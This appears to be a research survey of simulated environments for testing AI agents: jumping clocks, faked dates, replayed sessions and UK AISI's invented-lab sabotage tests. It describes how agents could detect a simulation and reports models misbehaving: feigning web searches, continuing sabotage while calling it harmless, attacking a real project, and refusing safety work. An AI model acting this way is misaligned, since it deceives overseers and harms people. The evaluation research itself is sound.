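The choice of mode has a large effect on pass rates. On the 160 tasks that test timing, GPT-5 with high reasoning passed 0% when its thinking time counted and 34.4% when every action took a second. Claude 4 Sonnet went from 8.1% to 26.7%. Both models are old now, but slow thinking would still use up any model's time on these tasks, which last at most five minutes. Slow thinking would matter much less in the 14-day project, where thinking takes up about 1% of the time.

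ARE saves time only when the agent calls a wait tool, so an agent that keeps checking its inbox instead gets no speed-up. One wait tool pauses for a set time, and another pauses until the next notification. Normally the clock advances in small fixed steps. When the agent calls a wait tool, the platform switches to what Meta's *Environment API* calls a queue-based loop, in which the clock jumps straight to the next event. If a colleague's reply is due in two minutes, the agent gets it almost at once, and the simulated clock moves forward two minutes. According to Meta's *Foundations*, the platform can run weeks or months of events in minutes, but Gaia2's short tasks do not test this.

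Keeping time consistent is fairly easy in Gaia2 because the agent can act only through the platform's 101 tools, one of which reports the time. Andrews and colleagues note that an agent running its own Python code would also need Python's time functions to match the simulation. This is a central problem for research agents, which run code constantly.

### SCLATE's clock flows and jumps

Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *SCLATE*, describe a test system for agents that work over many sessions and carry memories from one to the next. It runs Claude Code, Codex and a third agent program, Hermes, without changing their code. These programs have routines of their own, such as scheduled jobs, and some memory systems tidy up their notes every night. In Gaia2, only the task can put events on the timeline. In SCLATE, the agent program and the memory system can add theirs too, and a scheduler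 repeats the following steps:

1. Record the simulated time, the state of the simulated world and what the agent has done.
2. Ask every source of events for its next event.
3. If the agent or a background job is busy, advance the clock by the real time that has passed, and trigger the earliest event that is now due.
4. If nothing is busy, jump the clock to the earliest event and trigger it.
5. Add the event to the list of completed events, and stop when no source has any left.

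An event can deliver a message, change the simulated world, or start or stop the agent program. The clock needs to jump between events because a simulated month would otherwise take a real month to run. But it has to flow while a command is running, since a jump could make hours of simulated time pass mid-command, and the command might time out. Jumping is safe once nothing is busy, because nothing is running that could create an earlier event.

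Jung and colleagues trace one day of a run on MetaClaw, a benchmark of 346 workplace tasks spread over 30 simulated working days. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, started its session at 10:00 and finished the day's ten tasks by about 10:24. The clock then jumped 15.6 hours to 02:00, when the memory system took one second to merge eight saved facts into three. After that, the clock jumped eight hours to the next morning's session. Over the whole run, 70 jumps skipped 39.5 days in 22 real seconds, while the work itself took 11 hours.

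This design can simulate an agent that works while its experiments run, which mfhpo-simulator cannot. Suppose the agent in the two-machine example launches runs A and B, then spends 20 minutes writing code. SCLATE's clock would flow for those 20 minutes, then jump 59 hours and 40 minutes to the end of B. A result can also arrive while the agent is busy. In SCLATE's Gaia2 runs, 36% of notifications reached Claude Code during a series of tool calls, and the program held them until the current step ended.

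### How ordinary programs get the simulated date

Most Linux programs get the time by calling a function in a shared library loaded at startup. SCLATE uses an open-source tool, libfaketime, to change the time these programs receive. According to Debian's *faketime*, the tool uses a Linux feature called preloading to load a small library that intercepts calls for the time and for file dates. If the real time is 14:00 on Monday and the evaluator has set an offset of 84 hours, a program receives 02:00 on Friday. The computer's own clock does not change, and programs that the agent starts use the same offset.

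MetaClaw originally simulated the passing of days by writing dates into its prompts, so an agent that ran a clock command would have seen a different date. In SCLATE, the prompt and the clock show the same date. On the 23rd working day, Claude Code and Hermes both started their sessions with 15 April 2026 in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages. Clock commands returned the simulated time, two memory systems dated their records by it, and scheduled jobs ran when the simulated clock reached their scheduled time.

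When libfaketime reads its settings from a file, it rereads them only every 10 seconds by default, according to its documentation, libfaketime (2022). A program that was already running could therefore report the old time for up to 10 seconds after a jump, although the evaluator can turn this delay off.

### Checking the clock against Gaia2

Jung and colleagues checked whether the jumps distorted a test by running 50 Gaia2 scenarios on three systems: the original Gaia2, SCLATE with a clock that only flowed, and SCLATE with a clock that also jumped. Half the scenarios tested timing, and half required the agent to adapt to an event partway through. The same agent, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Hermes, attempted each scenario seven times on each system, making 1,050 runs.

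All three systems delivered every scheduled event in the same order. The median event arrived within 0.9 seconds of its scheduled time, and none was more than 2.0 seconds off. The pass rates overlapped, and a SCLATE run and a Gaia2 run of the same scenario gave different results about as often as two runs on the same system. In the 12,000 runs of SCLATE's main Gaia2 experiments, all 13,050 scheduled changes to the simulated world took place. Jung and colleagues could check the delay for 6,999 of these changes, and 98.7% of those had the delay that the scenario specified.

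The timing results are strong, but the comparison of pass rates has two weaknesses. Jung and colleagues had to change how Gaia2 ends and grades its runs, because the original rules failed every timing run by this agent, even those it finished on time. The change seems reasonable, but it means SCLATE matched a modified Gaia2. The agent also passed only about 14% of the timing tasks and 15% of the adaptation tasks on the full benchmark, so a distorted clock could not have lowered its score much.

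### The speed-up depends on idle time

Jumps take almost no real time, so a run lasts about as long as the agent and its background jobs are busy:

speed-up = simulated time ÷ real time ≈ 1 ÷ (1 − idle share)

The table shows the idle share, the fraction of simulated time in which nothing is busy, for some of SCLATE's runs and for the 14-day project.

| Run | Simulated time | Real time | Idle share | Speed-up |
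|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaClaw, median of 100 runs | 40 days | 5.9 hours | 99.4% | 162 |
| MetaClaw, the run described above | 40 days | 11.0 hours | 98.9% | 87 |
| Gaia2 timing task, largest gain | under 10 minutes | not reported | 77% | 4.3 |
| Gaia2 timing task, film-night invitations | 334 seconds | 201 seconds | 40% | 1.7 |
| 14-day project, real training (estimate) | 14 days | 14 days | 0% | 1 |
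| 14-day project, scheduled results (estimate) | 14 days | 4 hours | 98.8% | 84 |

MetaClaw saves so much time because the agent works for only a few minutes a day and the clock skips the nights and weekends. In the film-night task, the agent emailed four people and waited for their replies. The clock jumped 102 seconds to the first reply and then made two short jumps, but the agent was busy for most of the remaining time. About half of the timing runs had no jumps because the agent was never idle long enough.

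When nearly all the time is idle, small differences in working time have a large effect on the length of a compressed run. The two MetaClaw rows differ by half a percentage point in idle share, but one run is nearly twice as fast as the other. A model that is slower or thinks for longer would lengthen a compressed project proportionally.

### The 14-day project on a jumping clock

Like any accelerated clock, SCLATE would save no time on the 14-day project with real training, because the training would count as a background job and prevent the clock from skipping ahead. If the scheduler were told to ignore the job, the clock would jump three and a half days in about a second, before the job could complete even one of its 7.5-second steps. The agent would then find that the log had no new entries for days and reasonably conclude that the job had stalled.

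The evaluator therefore has to replace the job with a recorded or synthetic result and schedule that result as an event. When the agent launched a run, a stand-in for the training program would look up or generate the log and schedule the run to end 84 hours later. The clock would jump to that time once the agent had nothing left to do.

The log also has to fill up gradually. Making every log line an event would be slow. Eight runs of 40,000 steps have 320,000 lines, and the 70 jumps in the MetaClaw run took about 0.3 seconds each. At that rate, jumping to every line would take 28 hours. It would be better to schedule only the events that should wake the agent and, whenever the clock moves, to add all the log lines due by then.

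SCLATE's clock can jump ahead only when the agent ends its turn, perhaps after scheduling a later check through its agent program. Some agents instead wait by running a sleep command, and the clock runs in real time during any command. An agent that slept for an hour between checks would need 84 real hours to finish a single run. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to treat sleep commands as idle time or offer a wait tool like ARE's.

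Other parts of SCLATE's design would suit research tests well:

- The scheduler can let the clock flow while the evaluator's own code finishes. A language model could take two minutes to write a training log, and the agent would lose only two minutes of an 84-hour run.
- The scheduler asks for the next event afresh each time, so a run that the agent cancels can stop supplying events.
- The agent runs as a separate user that cannot open the scheduler's files, so it could not read results early.

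An agent with a real GPU could also run short jobs of its own. The clock would keep running during these jobs, and the simulator would not have to fake their logs.

### Programs that still see real time

libfaketime works only on programs that load shared libraries in the usual way. Debian's manual says that it fails on statically linked programs, which carry their own copies of the libraries, and on setuid programs, which run with the permissions of the user who owns them. Some programs also load system libraries by themselves and bypass the substitution. According to libfaketime's documentation, this seems to happen often with programs written in Go and with some versions of Java.

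All the agent programs and memory systems that Jung and colleagues tested load their libraries in the usual way, so the substitution worked on them. However, SCLATE gives agents access to the Gaia2 apps through setuid commands, which would have to get the simulated time another way. The problem could be more common in machine learning research, because Docker and Kubernetes, which many teams use to run jobs, are written in Go. An agent might see a job listed as having started two minutes ago when its log covered three days.

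Computers also keep a monotonic clock, which programs use to measure durations. libfaketime normally fakes this clock too, but Java programs usually hang unless the evaluator turns that off. The date in a Java program could then move forward by three and a half days while the monotonic clock advanced by one second. Linux also provides a text file with the number of seconds since the machine started, and replacing the clock functions does not change its contents.

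An agent can also bypass the substitution on purpose. In one example from the documentation, a user sets the date to 24 December 1999, then clears the preload setting for one command and gets the real date in April 2020. The setting is an environment variable, one of the named values that a program inherits when it starts. An agent that lists these variables, a routine step in debugging, would probably see the path of a library called libfaketime. According to the documentation, programs can detect the tool by looking for such variables and files.

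File dates may be the most troublesome. libfaketime shifts them along with the clock, which works well if the offset never changes, but SCLATE's offset grows with every jump. If libfaketime applies the current offset to every file, a log last written just before a nine-hour jump would appear nine hours newer afterwards. A stalled job would then seem to have just written to its log, and the agent would not see the sign that Claude Opus 4.5 misread in ResearchGym. Evaluators should check how file dates behave after a jump before using the system to study how agents handle stalled jobs.

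### Disagreement with the outside world

Changing the date inside a test does not affect other computers, so an agent with internet access can get the real date from a web server or time server with one command.

Some connections would also fail. A secure website has a certificate with an expiry date, and a program whose clock is ahead may reject a certificate that is still valid. A shift of two weeks would affect only certificates close to expiry, but a shift of several months would break many connections. Some cloud services refuse requests when the sender's clock is more than a few minutes wrong, so an agent might be unable to rent another GPU after the first jump. libfaketime's documentation also warns that a large offset can cause problems for tools that update software automatically.

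Dated content is harder to fix. If the 14-day project starts on today's date, the agent's clock runs ahead of the outside world. By simulated day 14, a software project that normally changes every day would appear to have had no changes for two weeks. If the project instead starts 14 days in the past, the agent can find papers and software versions released after its simulated date. The MetaClaw runs covered 16 March to 24 April 2026 in simulated time, and Jung and colleagues published their results in October. An agent run through those simulated weeks in September with web access could have installed software released months after its simulated date.

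The simplest solution is to cut off internet access and put copies of the necessary software and papers inside the test, with dates that fit the simulated clock. That would work for the 14-day project, which needs little from outside, but it would seriously restrict open-ended research like the shadow evaluations, where agents had access to the open web and rented their own GPUs.

### Whether agents noticed

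Jung and colleagues confirmed that the simulated date reached the agents, but did not measure whether the agents noticed that the clock was simulated. An assistant that files notes under today's date has little reason to question that date. A research agent would look at clocks more often, to plan around its deadline and to check that its runs were making progress.

SCLATE keeps transcripts of its runs, so a first check would be easy. An evaluator could search the transcripts for agents that listed their environment variables, cleared the preload setting or asked an outside server for the date.

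## Replaying real work: OpenAI's simulation of its internal coding agents

A simulated clock controls when an agent sees a result, but something still has to produce the result. In a research project, the agent needs more than loss curves. It also lists files, runs tests, checks which machines are free and reads colleagues' messages, and the responses all have to be consistent with each other. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI started from real sessions and had a language model fill in what was missing. The goal was to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release, not to test research skill or shorten experiments. But part of the study used coding sessions from OpenAI's own employees, which probably include a good deal of machine learning work.

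### A new model in an old conversation

In this method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, researchers take a real conversation with an existing model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next response. A grader model labels that response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. The share of responses with each label is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare its rates with the forecasts.

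OpenAI tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of 15 or about 7. When a real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that it would misbehave as often as its predecessor. They beat that assumption mainly where the rate had changed a lot.

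The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out where such errors came from, the researchers made two comparisons:

- GPT-5.4 rewrote responses in its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the environment.
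- GPT-5.4 rewrote responses in conversations with the older GPT-5.2. Comparing these with the first set showed the effect of using another model's conversations.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the environment errors came mainly from the software that generated the responses, which differed from what ChatGPT used, and they have since fixed this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports a median environment error of 1.2 for a later version, though that figure covers only disallowed content such as harassment.

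Evaluators of research agents could also use the first comparison, by running one agent on a few real projects and on simulated copies of them. Any consistent difference in behaviour would come from the simulation. This needs some real 14-day projects, but far fewer than testing every agent in real time would.

### How easily a model recognises ordinary tests

The researchers also measured how much a simulated conversation looks like a test. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it to classify each one as real use or an evaluation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives these results:

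| Source of the transcripts | Number | Classified as an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 300,000 | 5.38% |
| Simulated deployment | 224,000 | 5.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 10,000 | 99.99% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating on the scoring) | 1,000 | 100% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 3,000 | 100% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 1,000 | 99.93% |
| MonorepoBench, an internal coding test | 809 | 99.51% |
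| OpenAI-Proof Q&A, an internal research test | 360 | 98.89% |

The detector's reasoning relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it flagged came from users who were casually testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

The 5.12% figure is less impressive than it looks, because each simulated transcript was real except for its last response, so the detector had little invented text to detect. The conversations also excluded Codex sessions. The result is good evidence for starting from real requests, but weak evidence about whether a language model can fake tool output.

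### How the tool simulator answers a command

Coding sessions are harder to replay because a single session can contain hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on files, running services and the network. OpenAI cannot restore all of these to their state at the time of the original session. It also cannot give an unreleased model access to live systems, because the model might do the damage that OpenAI wants to predict.

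A second language model, the tool simulator, therefore writes the response each command would have received. The researchers used about 120,000 internal Codex sessions, sampled uniformly from those whose complete code they still had. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. GPT-5.5 redid the final turn, which is everything the agent does between the user's last message and the agent's reply, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

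The simulator had four aids. Suppose an employee had asked the agent why a training job kept crashing:

1. The original session shows what GPT-5.4 saw. If GPT-5.5 opens the same log, the simulator can return the same text, and if it asks for a slightly longer extract, the simulator can add plausible lines.
2. A container holds the code as it stood at the time, including files that nobody had yet put under version control. If GPT-5.5 runs a small test, the simulator can run it there and return the real output. This works only for commands that don't need the network or anything else outside the container.
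3. A database holds commands and responses from other sessions. If GPT-5.5 asks the cluster for the job's status, the simulator can look up what such an answer normally looks like.
4. Read-only access to network services lets the simulator look up a document or a message without being able to change anything.

The original session also preserves failures, such as a service that was briefly unavailable. The researchers consider this important because unexpected failures often lead to misbehaviour. Recorded sessions would also help with research agents, because they contain stalled jobs at their real frequency and the evaluator would not have to add any by hand.

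### The discriminator test

To measure realism, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the conversation up to the user's last message, followed by the real final turn and the simulated one in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated turn 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected by chance. Every aid the researchers tested seemed to help by itself, and the benefits added up.

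This is a large improvement, but the simulation may be less realistic than the judge's coin-flip accuracy suggests. Over eight rounds, the researchers had agents alternately improve the simulator's and the judge's prompts. This made the judge stronger, but it also tuned the simulator to get past that particular judge. Both were GPT-5.4, so the judge may miss the kinds of mistakes the simulator makes. The two turns also came from different agents, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the judge may have been reacting to their styles as well as to the tool outputs.

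An average near 50% can also hide obvious failures. If the judge always spotted the fake in 30% of the pairs but preferred it 71% of the time in the rest, the average would still be about 50%, so evaluators should check the result for each kind of command separately.

OpenAI later repeated the test with newer models. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra redid the final turn of 54,218 internal Codex tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge. The judge mistook the simulated turn for the real one 42.6% of the time, so it was right in 57.4% of cases. The agent, the judge and the tasks had all changed, so it is uncertain why the result differed from the earlier test. If the stronger judge was the reason, evaluators will have to retest their simulators with every new generation of models.

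OpenAI also searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected an evaluation. It found them in 9.6% of Astra's simulated turns and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. OpenAI regards the judge's 42.6% as better evidence about awareness, because several different models had produced the original sessions. But the judge's result only measures whether the two versions look different, not whether the agent inside the simulation became suspicious, and Astra did so more than three times as often as Sol on the same tasks. OpenAI found almost no difference between real and simulated sessions in reasoning about grading or monitoring.

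The suspicion does not seem to explain Astra's better behaviour. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model had voiced awareness, Astra received about 57% fewer. However, this check covers only awareness that the models wrote down.

For a propensity test, the most useful evidence comes from comparing the agent's behaviour in simulated and real sessions. When GPT-5.4 redid its own Codex sessions with simulated tools, OpenAI found rates of misbehaviour roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. A simulation with small visible flaws may be good enough if the agent behaves the same way in it.

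### How many pairs the test needs

A judge that is right in 11 of 20 pairs may just be lucky. The number of pairs an evaluator needs depends on how small an advantage the test has to detect. If the judge's true accuracy is p, the usual approximation is

pairs = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). To tell 55% from 50%, the evaluator needs

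[(0.98 + 0.42) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 780 pairs

A result near 50% doesn't prove that the simulation is perfect. If the judge is right in exactly half of 780 pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46.5% to 53.5%. The researchers drew on 120,000 sessions but do not state in the text how many pairs the 49.5% is based on, so its precision is hard to judge. The range also assumes that the pairs are independent. Pairs from the same project share code and quirks, so fifty of them provide less evidence than fifty pairs from different projects.

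The 14-day project would provide only eight real training logs. Producing 780 logs would take about 65,000 GPU-hours, so an evaluator would do better to test the simulator on public logs first.

### From one turn to a hundred results

OpenAI's judge saw one final turn, but an agent in a research loop sees many results, any of which could reveal the simulation. If each result has an independent 1% chance of containing a cue that the agent notices, the agent would notice the simulation in 63% of loops with 100 results (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To reduce this to 5%, the chance per result would have to be about 1 in 2,000.

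A discriminator test is too blunt to find such a low rate. Imagine that a share q of simulated turns contains a flaw that the judge always catches, and that the judge guesses on the others. Its accuracy is then

q + (1 − q) ÷ 2 = (1 + q) ÷ 2

OpenAI's judge achieved an accuracy of 50.5% against the simulator with all four aids, which would mean that 1% of turns had such a flaw. The table treats each turn as one result and assumes that the agent notices any flaw the judge would catch.

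| Judge's accuracy | Turns with a flaw | Loops of 10 turns with a flaw | Loops of 100 turns with a flaw | Pairs needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 78,000 |
| 51% | 2% | 18% | 87% | 19,600 |
| 55% | 10% | 65% | over 99% | 780 |
| 57.4% | 15% | 80% | over 99% | 360 |
| 88.4% | 77% | over 99% | over 99% | 11 |

An evaluator who runs 780 pairs and finds no significant difference therefore learns very little about a loop of 100 results, because a simulator could pass that test and still be detectable in most loops.

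These figures are only a rough guide, because results in a loop are not independent. If every simulated log lacks the spikes of a real one, an agent that misses this in the first log will probably miss it in the tenth. Fewer agents would then become suspicious than the table suggests.

But a loop also contains cues that no single result has, such as contradictions between results. The simulator might report 1.2 million training examples on Monday and 1.1 million on Thursday, though each answer would look fine alone. A hundred results form 4,950 pairs, so if each pair had even a 0.02% chance of a noticeable contradiction, 63% of loops would contain at least one. The simulator therefore needs to keep a record of everything it has reported to the agent and check new answers against it.

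The agent's task also differs from the judge's because the agent has no real version to compare with the simulated one, and nobody has asked it to look for a fake. But the agent can investigate, for example by trying to load a checkpoint that was supposedly saved, whereas a judge reading about the checkpoint can only decide whether the message looks plausible.

An evaluator also doesn't have to eliminate suspicion completely, because models sometimes suspect a test during real work. If turns were independent, the 0.76% rate in OpenAI's original sessions would lead to at least one suspicious remark in 7% of ten-turn loops, and Astra's 9.6% rate would lead to at least one in 64% of them. The two rates come from different models, so a fair comparison would run the same agent through real and simulated loops and measure how quickly its suspicion grows in each.

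### When the agent leaves the recorded path

The researchers acknowledge that the original session becomes less useful when the new model takes a substantially different path. The agent can't go very far from the record in one final turn, but the differences build up over a long project. If each decision had an 80% chance of matching the recorded one, only 17% of agents would still be on the recorded path after eight decisions.

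Suppose an evaluator has the complete record of one agent's 14-day project, and a new agent begins with a higher learning rate than the first agent tried. The record has no matching log, and the simulator's other aids can't supply one. The container could run the training code, but that would take the 3.5 days the evaluator wants to avoid. The database shows what a training log looks like, but not what loss this configuration would reach. The simulator can't start a job on the cluster because its access is read-only.

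The tool simulator would have to make up the loss curve, and it would have no more information about the correct curve than the generators built for that purpose. It would make sense to have a curve predictor supply the numbers once, and have the tool simulator use them whenever the agent opened the log, plotted the curve or asked for the final loss. Simulators that have no real record to draw on must invent everything else too. In one such test, run by the UK AI Security Institute and summarised by OpenAI, Astra sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in the simulation.

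An evaluator could avoid most of this by keeping the replay short, as OpenAI did, and starting it at many points. For example, the evaluator could start one agent on day 4 of a recorded 14-day project, when the first two runs have just finished, and another on day 12, when a run has failed and the deadline is close. Each agent would have real logs and files to work from and would take only one turn, so the evaluator could see what an agent does on day 12 without waiting 12 days.

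OpenAI has not used its method this way, and it would have some costs:

- The agent would inherit another agent's decisions. The test could show how it handles a failed run on day 12, but not whether its own planning would have led to one. In early experiments, OpenAI found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve its estimates, but these were estimates of how often a model misbehaves, not of how well a project turns out.
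- The dates would have to match. Besides faking the clock, the evaluator would have to correct the file dates, because restoring code from version control normally gives every file a new modification time.
- Rare behaviour would stay hidden. Even with its large samples, OpenAI does not expect to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. With 300 starting points, a behaviour would have to occur in about 1% of turns to have a 95% chance of appearing even once.

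### Asking about experiments that are already over

Another OpenAI test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, uses records of past research without simulating anything. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes its 20 problems, which came up in OpenAI's own research and engineering. Each took an OpenAI team more than a day to solve and delayed a major project by at least a day, and some affected the outcome of large training runs. The model gets a container with the code and the files that the original runs left behind. It has to find and explain the cause of a problem, such as strange training metrics or an unexpected drop in performance, and is scored on a single attempt.

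This compresses time thoroughly, because every experiment has already finished. The agent also can't depart from the recorded experiments, since its task is to make a diagnosis, not run a new experiment. But the test leaves out most of the research loop, because the agent doesn't choose the next experiment, wait for it or decide when to stop it. A high score would show only that the agent can interpret evidence other people collected.

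In December 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The test has 20 problems, each worth five percentage points, so it could not have revealed a small difference. OpenAI has since stopped using the test, and its review found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test's conditions. OpenAI does not say why, but the original teams may have found some answers by running a new experiment or asking a colleague, neither of which is possible with stored files alone. Anyone who builds a test from old records should first have a person solve each problem using only those records.

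The detector classified 98.89% of the OpenAI-Proof Q&A transcripts as evaluations, even though the code and files came from actual projects. This may matter little in a test of diagnosis, where knowing that the problem is old does not help the agent. A propensity test built from the same records would also need a request that an employee might plausibly make.

OpenAI's newer test suite includes a similar evaluation, in which models have to debug 41 real bugs from the company's internal experiments that took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. It also includes six tasks based on misbehaving models and faulty training environments that OpenAI found in its own experiments, and the model has to discover the problem without knowing what to look for. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol but still below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of high capability in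 AI self-improvement.

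## Inventing a lab's results: the UK AI Security Institute's simulated research assistant

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) starts from a written description and invents the rest, whereas OpenAI's tool simulator had real sessions to copy from. In UK AISI's tests, a model works as a research assistant inside a leading AI company, and a second language model writes the response to every command. The tests are meant to show whether the assistant would sabotage safety research. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports the first results, from November 2025, and gives examples of such sabotage, including hiding bugs in the systems that oversee a model and poisoning the training data of its successor. Inventing every result removes both the computation and the wait, although the institute did not design the tests to save time.

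### A company made of text

The institute builds each scenario from four choices: the purpose of the research, the work the assistant has to do, whether the research would change the assistant itself or some other model, and whether a user is present. In one combination, the purpose is to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and the assistant has to summarise experiments that trained several variants of that model. Nobody actually trained these variants, so the second model makes up the results when the assistant opens them.

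The tests run on Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for finding bad behaviour in models. An evaluator model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the first tests) reads the scenario and supplies everything around the tested model: the system prompt, the tool definitions, the user's messages and the response to each tool call. If the tested model refuses the task or says it is in a test, the evaluator can rewind the conversation to an earlier point and try something else, so one test can have several branches.

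Souly and colleagues found that Petri alone often made it clear that the scenario was a test, through suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake responses. They therefore recorded the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and built a scaffold, an added layer of software, that copies Claude Code's tools and its way of managing long conversations. The tested model sees what looks like a version of Claude Code for Anthropic's own staff. When Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from Petri with and without the scaffold, it judged the one without the scaffold more test-like 74% of the time.

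### No job ever runs

Suppose the agent in the 14-day project worked in a simulation like this. When it launched a run, the evaluator would reply with a job number. At the agent's next check, the evaluator could report that three and a half days had passed and the run had finished. The simulation would use no GPU, recorded log or scheduler, and the project would take only as long as the two models needed to write their messages. The evaluator would set the simulated time through the dates it wrote, so it would also have to keep those dates consistent.

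The evaluator writes only what the agent asks to see, which makes it hard to keep long logs consistent. At 30 tokens a line, the log of a 40,000-step run comes to 1.2 million tokens, far too many to write in advance. If the agent asks for the average loss over the last 1,000 steps, the evaluator has to make up an average before the individual losses exist. If the agent then prints those steps, the evaluator has to invent 1,000 losses with that average.

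The institute has also invented the work that comes before a test. Agents on long tasks regularly replace their history with a summary, a step called compaction, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) started most of their tests with a made-up summary. One describes about 18 hours of work on a cybersecurity challenge, including about twenty failed attempts and the times of several scans. The tested model then continues as if it were 18 hours into the job.

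An evaluator could write a similar summary for day 12 of the 14-day project without recording the first eleven days, but it would have to be consistent with anything the agent checked. The example summary mentions note and log files on disk, and the evaluator would have to invent their contents if the agent opened them.

### Asking models to tell simulation from real use

To measure realism, Souly and colleagues collected real Claude Code sessions from inside the institute, had a language model summarise each task, and ran the same tasks in the simulation. Since the tasks matched, any difference a model detected should come from the environment.

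The researchers used three measures. In pairwise comparison, a model read one real and one simulated transcript and said which was more likely to be a test. On these ordinary tasks, the best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 (Opus 4.5 Preview), was right 62% of the time, and most others did worse than chance. In questioning after the fact, they loaded a transcript into a model's context as if it were the model's own past work and asked whether it had been a test. The models answered yes about as often for real sessions as for simulated ones.

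This is a harder test for the simulator than OpenAI's, because the judge sees a whole invented session rather than one turn. If the judge guesses whenever it finds no obvious flaw, 62% accuracy means about 24% of the sessions had one. A weakness of the comparison is that Sonnet 4.5 did the work in all the real sessions, while each judge's own model did it in the simulated ones. A judge might rate its own style as more natural, which could help explain the scores below 50%.

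Every model did much better on the safety-research scenarios. Their explanations often mentioned the high stakes and sensitivity of the work, which was an easy clue because the real sessions contained little work of that kind. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the invented experiment results looked real.

The third measure counted unprompted remarks. A language model searched the transcripts for any mention of being tested, and people checked what it flagged:

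| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 Preview | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

A remark counted even if the model only raised the possibility and then carried on as if the work were real. GPT-5 never made one, but the researchers could not read its reasoning. The evaluator tends to rewind and abandon a branch when the model becomes suspicious, so the last branch contains fewer remarks than the test as a whole. Reporting only the last branch would make the simulation look more convincing than it was.

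None of the models sabotaged the research. A grader model flagged a few cases, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview often refused the work, and one reason they gave was that a model should not help train itself. There is a little evidence that the simulation was not the only cause, because Sonnet 4.5 also refused when a researcher asked for real help formatting the scenario descriptions.

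### Newer models and borrowed histories

By April 2026 the institute had 297 scenarios, each requiring the model to complete a whole research task alone. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports results for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Again, no model started sabotage on its own, and the two newest almost never refused. But when asked, all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that some of the models voiced suspicion at rates of 17% to 21%.

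In a second test, the institute had another model generate a history in which the assistant was already sabotaging the research, then cut the history off at various points and let the tested model continue. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued a history that included reasoning about sabotage, it presented the work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

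This is similar to starting an agent on day 12 of a recorded project, except that the earlier days are invented. It makes a rare situation easy to study. UK AISI treats the results as less direct evidence because a model may never inherit such a history in real use. A model could inherit one, however, in a company where several models work on the same project.

### Suspecting the tools, or suspecting the purpose

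In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real person's software project and described the person as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues followed this up in November by testing eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They counted separately how often each model suspected that internet services were simulated, that its tool results were fabricated, and that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended.

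These suspicions can bias a test in opposite directions. A model that thinks nothing is real may do things it would not do to real people, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. A model that thinks someone is checking its conduct may hold back and look safer than it is.

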